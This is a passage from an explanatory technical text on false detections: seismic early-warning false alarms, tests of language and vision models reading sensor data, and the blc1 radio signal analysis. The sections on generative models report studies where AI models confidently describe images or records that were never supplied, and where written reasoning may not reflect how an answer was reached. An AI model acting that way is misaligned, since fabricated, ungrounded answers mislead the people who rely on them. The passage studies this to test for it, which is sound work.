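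The problem would barely show in the error rates of individual stations. In the example, each station already makes about 1,050 false picks a year, and the distant earthquakes add five. This raises its error rate from 0.1% to about 0.1005%, but makes false coincidences almost 3,000 times as common. A developer who tests a picker on one station at a time could easily miss this, so the test should also count how often several stations make false picks in the same window.

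If every station runs the same neural network, all ten copies may misclassify an unfamiliar wave in the same way. Conventional triggers with identical settings have the same weakness. Agreement among the stations is then good evidence that a wave passed the stations, but weak evidence that it came from a local earthquake.

### Arrival times that fit one source

Association, the search for a common source, solves for an earthquake's three location coordinates and its origin time. By adjusting these four numbers, a program can often fit four P-wave arrivals almost perfectly, even if they are all false. It therefore needs a fifth pick to test the solution, unless it fixes the depth or also uses S waves.

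Even two stations provide a partial check. If P waves travel at 6 km/s and the stations are 60 km apart, their arrival times can't differ by more than 10 seconds, wherever the earthquake was. But two random picks in a 30-second window have a 56% chance of falling within 10 seconds of each other, so the software has to combine many such comparisons.

Good agreement doesn't guarantee that every pick is real. In December 2024 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that one of ShakeAlert's programs located it within 10 km of the true position, partly because a false pick at one station happened to improve the fit. A false pick could as easily have moved the estimate away from the true position.

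Stations that record nothing also provide evidence. A magnitude 5.9 earthquake should be obvious at every working station for many kilometres. If five stations near Carson City report one and twenty working stations among them record nothing, the earthquake almost certainly did not happen. An early-warning system has less of this evidence in the first seconds, because the waves have reached only the closest stations. It can still check whether any station closer to the supposed source has failed to record waves that should already have reached it.

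### Plausible size and place

At about 12:38 pm on 16 October 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake occurred near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, at a depth of 160 km. Two minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued a false warning to people from Hokkaido to central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and shaking of intensity 7, the highest level on the Japanese scale. It withdrew the warning after eight minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. The strongest shaking in Japan had an intensity of 1, the newspaper reported in *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*.

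The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. An earthquake of magnitude 9.9 would release about 30,000 times as much energy as the one that had actually happened.

JMA's first magnitude estimates were reasonable. They ranged from 6.2 to 7.6, and the estimate jumped to 9.9 more than a minute after the first detection, according to Récord's *¿Sismo de 9.9 en Japón?* (2026). By then the software had placed the source far to the east of Kamchatka and was using data from stations about 1,800 km from that location, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵*.

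Seismic waves weaken as they travel, so a given amplitude at a station implies a larger earthquake if the source is farther away. Magnitude formulas therefore include a correction for distance. JMA official Ayataka Ebita explained in Blu Radio's *Por error, Japón lanzó alerta por el terremoto más devastador* (2026) that the agency's software used a formula designed for earthquakes in Japan. The formula was not a trained neural network, but it failed in a similar way by giving a precise answer far outside the conditions it was made for.

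After a false warning in 2020, JMA guarded against this by stopping the software from calculating magnitudes with data from stations more than 700 km from the estimated source. That setting disappeared during a system update in 2022, according to the Jiji Press report *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan*.

A second fault turned the bad magnitude into a public warning. JMA's warnings cover an area between 20 and 50 degrees north and 120 and 154 degrees east, and the first estimated source was outside it. To predict the shaking, the software moved the source to the northern Kuril Islands, which are closer to Japan, but kept the magnitude of 9.9. Another Jiji Press report, *緊急地震速報「震度７」誤発表、計算プログラムにミス*, explains that JMA had introduced a rule in 2023 requiring the magnitude and shaking calculations to use the same source, but its programmers had not fully implemented it.

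Replaying old recordings could have exposed the first fault. If JMA had run the data from the 2020 false warning through the updated software in 2022, the missing 700 km rule would probably have produced a wrong magnitude again. An agency that keeps the recordings behind every false alert can repeat this test after each update. It can also test a learned picker on the same recordings, and run the picker alongside the existing system for some months before it issues alerts.

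#### Limits and consistency checks

A simple limit on magnitude would also have caught the Japanese error. According to Blu Radio, 9.9 is the highest magnitude that JMA's system can transmit, and an output at the top of its range is itself a warning sign. Journalists asked Ebita why the software had not flagged such an extraordinary value. He replied that JMA still had to examine the system's internal calculations, according to UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停*.

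A magnitude limit of 9.5 would still let a false magnitude of 8.5 through. A rule against sudden jumps would be stricter, but it could delay the warning of an enormous earthquake, whose estimated magnitude grows while the fault is still breaking. The rule would not have helped in Nevada either, where ShakeAlert (2025) lists the first, highest and last estimates as 5.9.

As a more general check, software can use the final magnitude and location to predict the amplitude at each station, then compare it with the recording. In Japan, the software had calculated a magnitude of 9.9 from a very distant source, but an earthquake of that size in the northern Kurils would have produced much stronger waves than the stations recorded. This check needs no special rule for Kamchatka or magnitude 9.9.

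A smaller mistake in location can also inflate a magnitude. On 3 June 2024 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Japan's Noto region, and JMA briefly estimated it at 7.4 and warned a much larger area than necessary. Noguchi explains the error in *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応*. The software had placed the source under Toyama Bay, at a depth of 30 km instead of 14 km, and used that location to calculate how long the P wave would last at each station before the S wave arrived. The resulting time window was too long, so the software measured part of the stronger S wave as if it were a P wave.

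JMA has considered a check based on the ratio of horizontal to vertical motion. A high ratio would suggest that the window includes part of the S wave. The check doesn't use the estimated location, so it can work even when that location is wrong.

### Known distant earthquakes

One Saturday morning in November 2026, the USGS website listed a magnitude 3.0 earthquake at 5:24 am near Hetch Hetchy Reservoir in California. The seismometers had actually recorded waves from a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in Russia. Steven Sobieszczyk of USGS said the agency's automatic systems had mistaken the passing waves for a new event, and that USGS deals with this problem every time there is a large earthquake anywhere in the world. Analysts reviewed the data and removed the report.

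NBC San Diego's *False Quakes Rattle Scientists* reports that an earthquake under the Sea of Okhotsk led automatic systems to falsely report smaller ones in California and Idaho. Kate Hutton, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, said that large, deep earthquakes can cause errors even at very distant stations. One reason is that waves from a deep source pass only once through the upper layers of the Earth, which absorb high frequencies most strongly. They therefore keep more of their high frequencies than waves from a shallow source, and look more like waves from a small earthquake nearby.

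Software can check for this once the distant earthquake has been located, by calculating when its waves should reach each station and comparing those times with the new picks. Waves from Kamchatka take roughly ten minutes to reach California, which usually gives an automatic system enough time to locate their source. The speed at which the waves cross the network also helps distinguish distant earthquakes from nearby ones. P waves from a nearby, shallow earthquake cross the surface at about 6 km/s, so they take around 17 seconds to travel between stations 100 km apart. Waves from Kamchatka arrive steeply from below and would cross the same distance in about 6 seconds.

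When a detected local event coincides with waves from a distant earthquake, the software can test whether the distant source explains the picks better than a local one does. If the result is unclear, it can hold a small event for an analyst, just as a detector can abstain on an unfamiliar window. Deleting every coinciding event would remove real local earthquakes that occur while the waves pass, and a large earthquake can disturb distant seismometers for an hour or more.

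#### The false events of March 2026

Waves from a distant earthquake may also have caused several false detections on a Monday night in March 2026. USGS's automatic system listed earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 across Northern California, including two off the coast near San Francisco, one near Yreka in the far north and one near Shaver Lake in the Sierra Nevada. SFist reports that the listings were gone from USGS's earthquake site the next day. The system sent no loud phone alarms.

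Newsbomb's *Τεχνικό πρόβλημα της USGS προκάλεσε ψευδείς ειδοποιήσεις για σεισμό* says the events appeared within a minute of one another, shortly before 10 pm. Several unrelated earthquakes of similar size hundreds of kilometres apart would be a remarkable coincidence. The public also sent few reports to "Did You Feel It?", a USGS website that collects accounts of shaking. (That is weak evidence for the offshore events, which few people would have felt anyway.)

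News reports gave only general explanations, such as interference or processing errors. But an earthquake had struck near Tonga at 9:37 pm California time that evening, according to the time given in Zougla's *Ισχυρός σεισμός 7,6 Ρίχτερ στην Τόνγκα* (2026). AccuWeather's *Strongest earthquake of 2026 strikes near Tonga in Pacific Ocean* (2026) gives its magnitude as 7.5 and its depth as about 240 km. P waves from Tonga take 11 to 12 minutes to reach California, so they would have arrived just before 9:50 pm and crossed the northern half of the state in well under a minute.

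The timing makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. SFist gives the time of one false event as 8:48 pm, which would be before the Tonga earthquake. The one-hour difference could come from confusing standard time with summer time. The recordings would show whether the waves came from Tonga, since those waves would have crossed the stations from the south-west in a predictable order.

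### Human review and its delay

An analyst can recognise many of these errors quickly, but an early warning often has to be sent before an analyst can check it. ShakeAlert produced its first estimate for the Cape Mendocino earthquake 15 seconds after the earthquake began. S waves, which usually do more damage than P waves, travel at about 3.5 km/s and reach a town 100 km away in about 29 seconds. An alert sent at 15 seconds therefore gives people there at most 14 seconds to take cover. If an analyst took one minute to check the estimate, the S waves would already have travelled about 260 km, and everyone within that distance would receive the alert after the waves had reached them.

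JMA's warnings are therefore fully automatic, according to Lianhe Zaobao. This can be the right choice when missing an earthquake is much worse than a false alarm, but the automatic checks then have to catch errors on their own. For a small event like the one near Hetch Hetchy, waiting a few minutes for an analyst does much less harm, because nobody has to take cover.

#### Labels for unreviewed events

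Agencies can also publish automatic results immediately and label them as unreviewed. USGS's *Recent Earthquakes in California and Nevada* (2026) labels a notice about a magnitude 1.0 earthquake near The Geysers as a computer-generated message that no seismologist has yet reviewed. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC), which collects reports from many national networks, marks automatic events "A" and expert-checked events "M".

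These labels help only if users notice them and other systems preserve them. On 10 November 2026, EMSC listed a magnitude 2.3 earthquake in south-western Slovakia that had not happened. Refresher reports that an automatic system in Hungary had misread waves from an Indian Ocean earthquake, and that EMSC had copied its result. Two organisations then listed the event because of the same mistake. Adrián Michálek of the Slovak Academy of Sciences advised people to check whether an EMSC entry has an A or an M.

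Programs that act on automatic reports also need to check the labels. In 2017, USGS sent an automatic email about a major California earthquake that had happened long before. Quakebot, a Los Angeles Times program that wrote news stories from such emails, published a story that the newspaper soon had to retract, according to WSVN's *Fake quake report of major California temblor a false alarm*. The email contained the usual warning that no seismologist had reviewed the information. It also gave a date in the future, which a one-line check could have caught.

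#### Retracting an alert

A retraction has to reach the people who received the original alert. After the Nevada alert, information about the earthquake disappeared from USGS's website within moments, but the agency didn't cancel the alert until about an hour after sending it, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. Someone who had only the message on their phone could have believed for most of that hour that the earthquake was real.

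The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) took eight minutes to cancel the public earthquake warning and sent a second alarm. It had issued exaggerated warnings before but had never cancelled one. Fourteen trams in Sapporo had stopped by then. Bullet trains between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi had also stopped, but their operator later said the warning was not the direct cause.

Delivery systems can also fail in ways that seismic checks would not catch. A fault at the phone company NTT Docomo kept its customers from receiving the Japanese warning, according to the Jiji Press report *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し*. In October 2023 ShakeAlert sent a drill message to Bay Area phones at 3:19 am instead of 10:19 am. USGS blamed a time-zone mix-up, which is consistent with the seven-hour difference between California summer time and Coordinated Universal Time.

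It makes sense to remove a false event from public maps and lists. USGS soon stated on its page for the Nevada earthquake that it had deleted the event from its websites and data feeds, according to The Washington Times (2025). But developers need the waveforms, the picks and the system's successive estimates. An agency could keep these in a separate archive with the cause of each error, so that developers could test the next version on real examples of failing links, distant earthquakes and software faults.

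## Using generative models to interpret or reconstruct sensor records

Phase pickers and similar detectors return scores and arrival times. A large language model can instead write a paragraph interpreting a record, and related models can generate new stretches of waveform. Both kinds of output look more complete than a score, but they can contain errors that are not apparent from the output itself.

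A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a few digits. It writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each from those likely to follow the question and the answer so far. A multimodal model also accepts other inputs, such as images. It can receive a sensor record as digits, as a plot or through a dedicated encoder, but each method loses some information.

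### Digits, plots and encoders

Writing sensor values as digits preserves them exactly but uses many tokens. In *MULTISEISMO*, Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report that a waveform of 100,000 samples can exceed 400,000 tokens. At that rate, one of PhaseNet's 30-second windows would take about 36,000. To fit seismic records into the language model Phi-4, they reduced each one to 1,024 samples. The records in their dataset last 990 seconds on average, so this leaves about one sample per second. Capturing an oscillation takes at least two samples per cycle, so frequencies above about 0.5 Hz, which include much of the signal from a small nearby earthquake, are lost or distorted.

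A plot takes far fewer tokens but has a limited number of pixels. If it is 1,000 pixels wide, each column represents three samples of a 30-second window, or 8,640 samples of a full day at the same sampling rate. Plotting software also usually stretches the vertical axis to fit the data, so quiet noise fills the image as it fills PhaseNet's input after scaling.

A dedicated encoder is a separate network that compresses the raw numbers before the language model receives them. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes one for seismic waves, gravitational waves and other signals. The encoder first reduces the number of samples by an amount that depends on the input. The language model can't recover any detail that the encoder discards, and the encoder has its own training distribution.

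*Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou and Yu, 2024) tested whether multimodal models detect anomalies better when a time series is given as digits or as a plot. Zhou and Yu generated sets of 400 artificial series, each 1,000 samples long, with anomalies that included sudden spikes, changes in trend and changes in frequency. They then asked four models to list the anomalous stretches. The models generally did better with plots, but the two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, found changes in frequency more easily in digits. Zhou and Yu suggest running a Fourier analysis, which separates a signal into its frequencies, before giving such data to a model.

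When the models received the series as digits, shortening each one from 1,000 samples to 300 improved the results, even though it removed information. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally made results worse. Zhou and Yu used a false example to teach a model to add without carrying. This cut Gemini's accuracy on five-digit sums from 100% to 12% but barely changed the models' ability to find anomalies. The written reasoning in an answer may therefore have little to do with how the model found the anomaly.

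Zhou and Yu tested 2024 models on simple artificial signals and found no evidence that the models could understand subtler real anomalies. Newer models have been more capable on broader tests. In *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 0.74 when it received time series as text, though its scores on four subsets ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. General-purpose models consistently beat models adapted to time series. ITFormer, a model adapted for aircraft engine data, did much worse than an ordinary language model in other fields.

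Munikoti and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish seismic events from noise in waveforms, a task closer to a monitoring station's work. They also built SeisModal by adding an encoder to an existing multimodal model and training it on seismic questions. SeisModal scored 0.675 on questions about waveforms, compared with 0.045 for the original model.

That score, called BLEU, measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. "The record shows noise" shares most of its words with "The record shows an earthquake", so a wrong answer can score well. Training also teaches a model the expected wording, which raises the score even if the model doesn't classify records any better. Phi-4 sometimes replied that the data were insufficient for a definite classification, which may be sensible but would score badly. The results therefore don't give a false positive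 rate for any model.

### Good descriptions of telescope images

Optical surveys look for supernovae and other changes in the sky by subtracting an old image from a new one. A real change should leave a round spot in the difference image, but cosmic rays, satellites and misaligned images also leave marks. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and 15 annotated examples for each of three surveys. For every candidate, the model received the new, old and difference images, then classified the change as real or bogus and explained why.

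| Survey | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS | 93.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| MeerLICHT | 98.7% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| ATLAS | 94.5% | 88.5% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence that the model used the images. The instructions were the same for every candidate in a survey, so the model could not have identified the real ones from the text alone.

But roughly half the candidates in these tests were real. Judging by the table, the model accepted about 10% of the artefacts from ATLAS and MeerLICHT, and about 5% of those from Pan-STARRS. If only one candidate in 100 were real, then at a false positive rate of 10%, about ten of every eleven candidates the model accepted would be artefacts.

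Twelve astronomers rated the explanations for 200 MeerLICHT candidates on a scale from 0 (a complete hallucination) to 5 (a perfectly coherent description), and the average was above 4. They judged whether the text matched the images but could not tell whether the features it mentioned had determined the classification. A model could classify a candidate by the sharpness of its edge and then write about its round shape, because the instructions describe real sources as round.

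A researcher could test this by erasing or altering the feature named in the explanation and checking whether the classification changes. Another test is to swap in images of a different candidate and check whether the description changes with them. Stoppa and colleagues describe neither test in their article.

The researchers also had Gemini rate its own explanations, and it tended to give lower ratings to explanations for misclassified candidates. These ratings could help astronomers decide which cases to check first. Adding a few of the low-rated cases to the examples raised accuracy on MeerLICHT from 93.4% to about 96.7%. But they chose those cases from the same dataset they used to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on new data.

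### Answers without any evidence

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would describe images that didn't exist. The researchers wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions researchers often use in benchmarks raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

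Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, are the closest case to a seismic trace. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose an electrocardiogram they had not supplied. They did the same for four other kinds of medical image, and for all five, the model reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. Heart attacks were among its most common diagnoses.

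A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the evidence. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on the same kind of questions. The models could evidently get many of the answers from the wording of the questions and patterns in the benchmarks.

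Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image. This left 240 of 1,042 questions on a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The drop makes the model seem to use the images less than it did, because the procedure kept only questions that the model had answered incorrectly without them. Random guessing among the five options would score about 20%.

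GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories when it was told to guess without an image than when the image was left out without mention. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a data link fails should therefore remove the record without telling the model.

A blank input may be easier to reject than a plausible wrong one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten models with blank images and with real images of the right kind but not the ones the questions were about. Special training reduced the rate of ungrounded answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, and all the remaining ungrounded answers were about the wrong images rather than the blank ones. The trained models also declined some questions about valid images.

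*Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answers produced without an image leave a recognisable trace in a model's internal values. A developer with access to those values might be able to use the trace as a warning, but users of most commercial models don't have that access.

A short search found no published test that gave language models pure seismic or radio noise, or that compared leading questions about such data with neutral ones. The results on missing images suggest that both tests are needed. Examples of leading questions are "When does the S wave arrive?", which presupposes that the record contains an S wave, and "What message does this signal carry?", which presupposes a sender.

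A prompt can encourage a model to report an anomaly even when it allows for there being none. Zhou and Yu's standard prompt instructed the model to "detect ranges of anomalies", then to return an empty list if there were none. In their set of point anomalies, 117 of the 400 series had no anomalies. Their main score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't measure how often the models reported an anomaly in these clean series.

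### Forecast, denoised and filled-in waveforms

Other generative models produce waveforms instead of text. *Data-Driven Forecasting of three-Component Seismograms Using Transformer Architectures* (Esmail, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes SeismoGPT, a model trained to continue an earthquake record. It works much like a language model, but each token is 16 samples of ground motion, or about 8.4 seconds. The model predicts one token at a time and adds each to the record before predicting the next, so early errors can affect everything that follows.

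The researchers used 3.9 million noise-free simulated seismograms. In each test, SeismoGPT received the record from the P wave until at least the arrival of the S wave, then forecast the next 120 or 240 seconds. They compared the forecasts with the true records using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match in shape and timing, and 0 for no match. The median correlation was between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the test and the direction of motion.

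A high median can hide severe failures. In one test, the median for vertical motion was 0.97, but the mean was only 0.81 because some forecasts were very poor. Esmail and colleagues show three forecasts from the worst 5%, with correlations of 0.11, 0.16 and 0.03. All three look like real seismograms, with oscillations that grow and fade as expected and a plausible mix of frequencies, but their peaks and troughs are out of step with the true record.

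A simple wave shows why this kind of error is hard to see. If a forecast repeats a wave of period $T$ perfectly but shifts it by $\delta$ seconds, its correlation with the true wave is

$$\text{correlation} = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi\delta}{T}\right)$$

Shifting a wave with a 20-second period by 1 second gives a correlation of 0.95 with the original. A shift of 5 seconds gives 0, and a shift of 10 seconds gives −1, because every peak coincides with a trough. The wave's height and frequency are the same in all three cases, so a power spectrum, which shows how much power a signal has at each frequency but not its timing, cannot detect the shift.

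An analyst can see the mismatch by plotting the forecast over the true record, but in real use that record does not exist yet, and the forecast looks as convincing as a good one. In two of the three examples, the forecast error had about 1.8 times the power of the true signal, so a flat line at zero would have been more accurate.

Esmail and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained SeismoGPT to match both the waveform over time and its spectrum, because a purely spectral target doesn't penalise timing errors. The drift still occurred, even though the test records were easier than real ones would be, since they contained no noise and came from the same simulated Earth as the training records.

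Live forecasts would have another disadvantage. The researchers scaled each component by its largest value in the trace, which often comes from the surface waves that arrive after the S wave. If that value falls in the part to be forecast, the scaled input contains information about how strong the coming waves will be, which a live system wouldn't have.

#### Removing noise

A denoising network estimates the clean signal behind a noisy record. Developers usually train it on known signals with noise added, and if they penalise the squared error, its best output is the average of all the clean signals that could have produced the record. In the simplest case, where the values of the signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, that average is

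$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}\, y$$

where $y$ is the recorded value, and $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the power of the signal and of the noise in the training data. If the two were equal, the formula would return half of any input, including pure noise. The output depends on what the training data led the network to expect.

Real denoising networks are more flexible and can learn to output almost nothing for ordinary noise, but glitches can still produce large outputs, as they did in the 12-hour LIGO test. After denoising, a glitch may look more like a real gravitational wave than it did in the raw data.

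A high score from a phase picker on a denoised record is not independent support for a detection, because the denoiser may have produced the features that raised the score. Analysts should check for the wave in the original record too. They can also subtract the denoised record from the original, which will leave an upside-down copy of any wave the network added. This subtraction won't reveal a real glitch that the network kept as signal.

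#### Filling gaps

A model can also fill a gap left by a failed data link. The result may be useful for a program that needs continuous input, but it contains no new measurements, only what the model derives from the surrounding record and its training data. Software should mark the filled samples and ignore any picks made in them. Otherwise, a generated wave could be counted as one of the station detections used to confirm an earthquake.

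Developers can test a gap-filling model by hiding stretches of complete records and comparing the model's output with the hidden data. They should measure errors in timing as well as in spectrum, and report the worst cases along with the median. Some hidden stretches should contain the start of an earthquake, because a model could not predict it from the preceding noise.

### A control with matched noise

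Before using a language model on sensor records, an operator can measure how often it describes events that aren't there. The test needs both records of confirmed events and noise records with a similar spectrum, so that the model can't tell them apart by frequency alone.

One way to make the noise uses the same property that hides errors in forecasts, namely that a power spectrum contains no timing information. Software computes the Fourier transform $X(f)$ of a real record, keeps the strength of each frequency, and replaces its phase, which sets the position of the peaks and troughs, with a random angle $\theta(f)$:

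$$\tilde{x}(t) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left[\,|X(f)|\, e^{i\theta(f)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which converts the spectrum back into a waveform. For the result to be real-valued, $\theta(-f)$ must equal $-\theta(f)$. The new record has the same power spectrum as the original, but the earthquake's energy is spread across the whole window and the P and S arrivals are gone.

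This kind of noise is fairly easy to recognise because it has no sharp onsets, so the test should also include real noise from the same stations, including glitches and vibrations from passing lorries. An analyst should first check these recordings for small earthquakes missing from the catalogue.

The operator then gives every record a random code and prepares them all with the same length, scaling and plot style. File names, dates and station names should not reveal which records are real. Someone else should keep the key until all the answers are scored.

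The question should be neutral, such as "Does this record contain an event, no event, or is it impossible to tell?" Asking a leading version about the same records, such as "Describe the earthquake in this record", measures how much the wording affects the answers. Each question should go into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each record should be run several times. Repeated answers about one record are not independent tests, so with 100 noise records and five runs of each, the operator should first calculate how often the model describes an event in each record, then average over the 100 records. If the model never describes an event, then probably fewer than 3% of such noise records would lead it to describe one at least once in five runs.

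Suppose the test gives these results for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Describes an event in real event records | 95% | 95% |
| Describes an event in matched noise | 5% | 60% |
| Describes an event when no record is attached | 0% | 60% |
| Chance that a described event is real, if 1 record in 100 contains one | 16% | 1.6% |

Both models find 95% of the real events, and their descriptions might be equally fluent. But when model B describes an event, that barely changes the odds that one occurred, because model B also describes events in most of the noise records.

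Another test checks whether the details of a description come from the record. The operator can shift the earthquake signal ten seconds later in the window and ask the model for the arrival time again. If the stated time doesn't also shift by about ten seconds, the model probably didn't get the time from the waveform.

The results apply only to the model version the operator tested. Stoppa and colleagues repeated their MeerLICHT experiment about six months later, after Google had updated the model under the same name, and average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.2%. A later update could just as easily lower accuracy, so an operator should keep the coded records and repeat the test regularly.

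## Deciding whether someone caused an unexplained signal

A detection can pass every check on instruments, arrival times and amplitudes and still have no agreed cause. Investigators may then have to decide whether an agent, such as a person, a government or an extraterrestrial civilisation, produced it. Ruling out the familiar explanations one by one does not show that an agent was responsible unless the list of explanations is complete.

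### The odds of an agent

Let $A$ be the claim that an agent caused the signal, $E$ the claim that anything else did, and $D$ the data. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds of an agent:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(E\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid E)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible an agent was before the signal arrived. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the data are under $A$ than under $E$. An agent can remain very unlikely even when this ratio is large. For example, if the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the likelihood ratio is 100, the odds of an agent rise to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

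What belongs in $E$ depends on the claim. In a search for extraterrestrial transmitters, for example, human radio interference is part of "everything else", even though people cause it. $E$ also has to include causes that nobody has thought of:

$$P(D\mid E) = \sum_i w_i\,P(D\mid C_i) + w_U\,P(D\mid U)$$

Here the $C_i$ are the listed causes, $U$ stands for all unlisted causes, and the weights $w$, which add up to 1, describe how common each cause is.

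Suppose an agent would produce data like these 10% of the time, while the listed causes would do so once in a million. An investigator who ignores $U$ gets a likelihood ratio of 100,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an agent. If unlisted causes have a weight of 1% and produce such data 10% of the time, $P(D\mid E)$ rises to about 0.001 and the ratio falls to 100. The odds of an agent are then 1 to 100, a thousand times lower than when unlisted causes were ignored.

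Nobody can measure that allowance directly. The best guide is probably how often past signals in the same field that fit no listed explanation later turned out to have an ordinary one.

An anomaly flag can't replace this calculation. A low familiarity score shows that the known classes fit the data badly, so $P(D\mid C_i)$ is small for the causes in the training data, but it doesn't estimate $P(D\mid A)$ or $P(D\mid U)$. If a detector flags 90% of artificial signals and 90% of natural signals of a new kind, a flag doesn't favour either explanation.

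A classifier whose only classes are "earthquake" and "explosion" can't identify a third cause, such as a collapsing mine. If a collapse produces raw outputs of −3 for earthquake and −1 for explosion, softmax gives explosion a score of 0.88. That score only compares the two classes, so it doesn't measure whether the record looks more like a collapse than like either of them.

### A signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

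In April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was observing Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, mainly to study its flares. Breakthrough Listen searched the same data for transmitters and found a signal at 982.002 MHz that lasted about five hours. The team named it blc1.

*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains why the signal deserved attention. It was less than 4 Hz wide, too narrow for any known natural source. Its frequency drifted at a smoothly changing rate, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting body. It also seemed to appear only when the telescope pointed at the star.

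People discovered blc1 without machine learning, by looking through the results of turboSETI, a program that searched for drifting lines above a fixed strength. Sheikh and colleagues then ran a series of checks on the signal, which they have since turned into a ten-step list for future signals.

#### Ruling out the listed causes

The first step was to confirm that the telescope and recorder had worked normally. The second was to look for a fainter version of the signal in the nine recordings made while the telescope pointed elsewhere. These were less sensitive than the recordings of the star, because they lasted 5 minutes instead of 30 and most were aimed at quasars, which emit radio noise of their own. Sheikh and colleagues estimated the loss of sensitivity as

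$$\sqrt{\frac{30}{5}} \times \frac{48}{38} \approx 3$$

where 48 and 38 are the noise levels with and without a quasar. Since blc1 had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 18, it should have reached about 6 in these recordings, enough to be visible. Eight of them contained nothing. The ninth had a faint line near the right frequency, but the line didn't drift, and the team considered it inconclusive.

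For the third step, they asked the observatory and the Australian communications regulator about known transmitters and found none at that frequency, which is in a band reserved for aircraft.

The fourth step was to test whether a moving transmitter could explain the drift. The frequency rose by about 400 Hz in five hours. If the transmitter itself kept a constant frequency, its speed along the line of sight must have changed by

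$$\Delta v = c\,\frac{\Delta \nu}{\nu} = 3\times10^8 \times \frac{400}{982\times10^6} \approx 120 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 440 km/h, spread smoothly over five hours. Vehicles and aircraft fast enough to produce the drift would have passed too quickly, and the drift of satellite signals would have varied too much. None of the space probes above the horizon matched either. A drifting electronic oscillator could still have produced the signal, although these common devices usually drift too little or too erratically to look like a moving object in space.

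The fifth step was to compare the drift with the motions of the Earth and of Proxima Centauri's planets. The drift did not match what the Earth's motion would produce for a source in that direction, but a transmitter on one of the planets could produce a drift of about that size. This only weakly supports an alien transmitter, since planetary motion could explain a wide range of drifts.

At this stage, every specific cause on the list fitted the signal badly. An investigator who stopped here and ignored the possibility of an unlisted cause would have overestimated the probability of an alien transmitter.

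#### Finding the signal's relatives

The team next searched for similar signals at other times and frequencies. In the other recordings from the same week, they found four faint signals like blc1 that turboSETI had missed. About 7,000 archived observations contained one more, recorded four days before blc1. Three of these five signals clearly continued when the telescope pointed elsewhere, which identified them as interference.

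If one device transmits on several frequencies, its signals should all drift in proportion to their frequency, whether the cause is motion or a warming oscillator. The search at other frequencies found 111 signals besides blc1 with the right proportional drift at the right time. The software had already rejected them all because they appeared in the OFF recordings. On visual inspection, 36 had nearly the same shape as blc1, and another 27 were mirror images of it, with the same changes in drift but in the opposite direction.

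Intermodulation can produce such a family. When electronic signals at frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ mix, they create new ones at

$$f = m f_1 + n f_2$$

where $m$ and $n$ are whole numbers, positive or negative. If $f_2$ drifts upwards, products with a positive $n$ do too, while those with a negative $n$ drift downwards. This explains the mirror images, which would be very hard to explain by a single moving transmitter.

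The spacing between the signals supported this explanation. Three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 MHz, differed from blc1 by whole multiples of 2.000004 MHz, to within about 100 Hz. Electronic devices often contain clock oscillators that run at about 2 MHz. A random frequency would fall that close to a multiple about once in 10,000 tries. The team had many signals and possible spacings to choose from, which makes a chance match more likely than that, but two other groups of lookalikes had the same unusual spacing. The three lookalikes also appeared when, and only when, the team's four archival signals at 982 MHz did.

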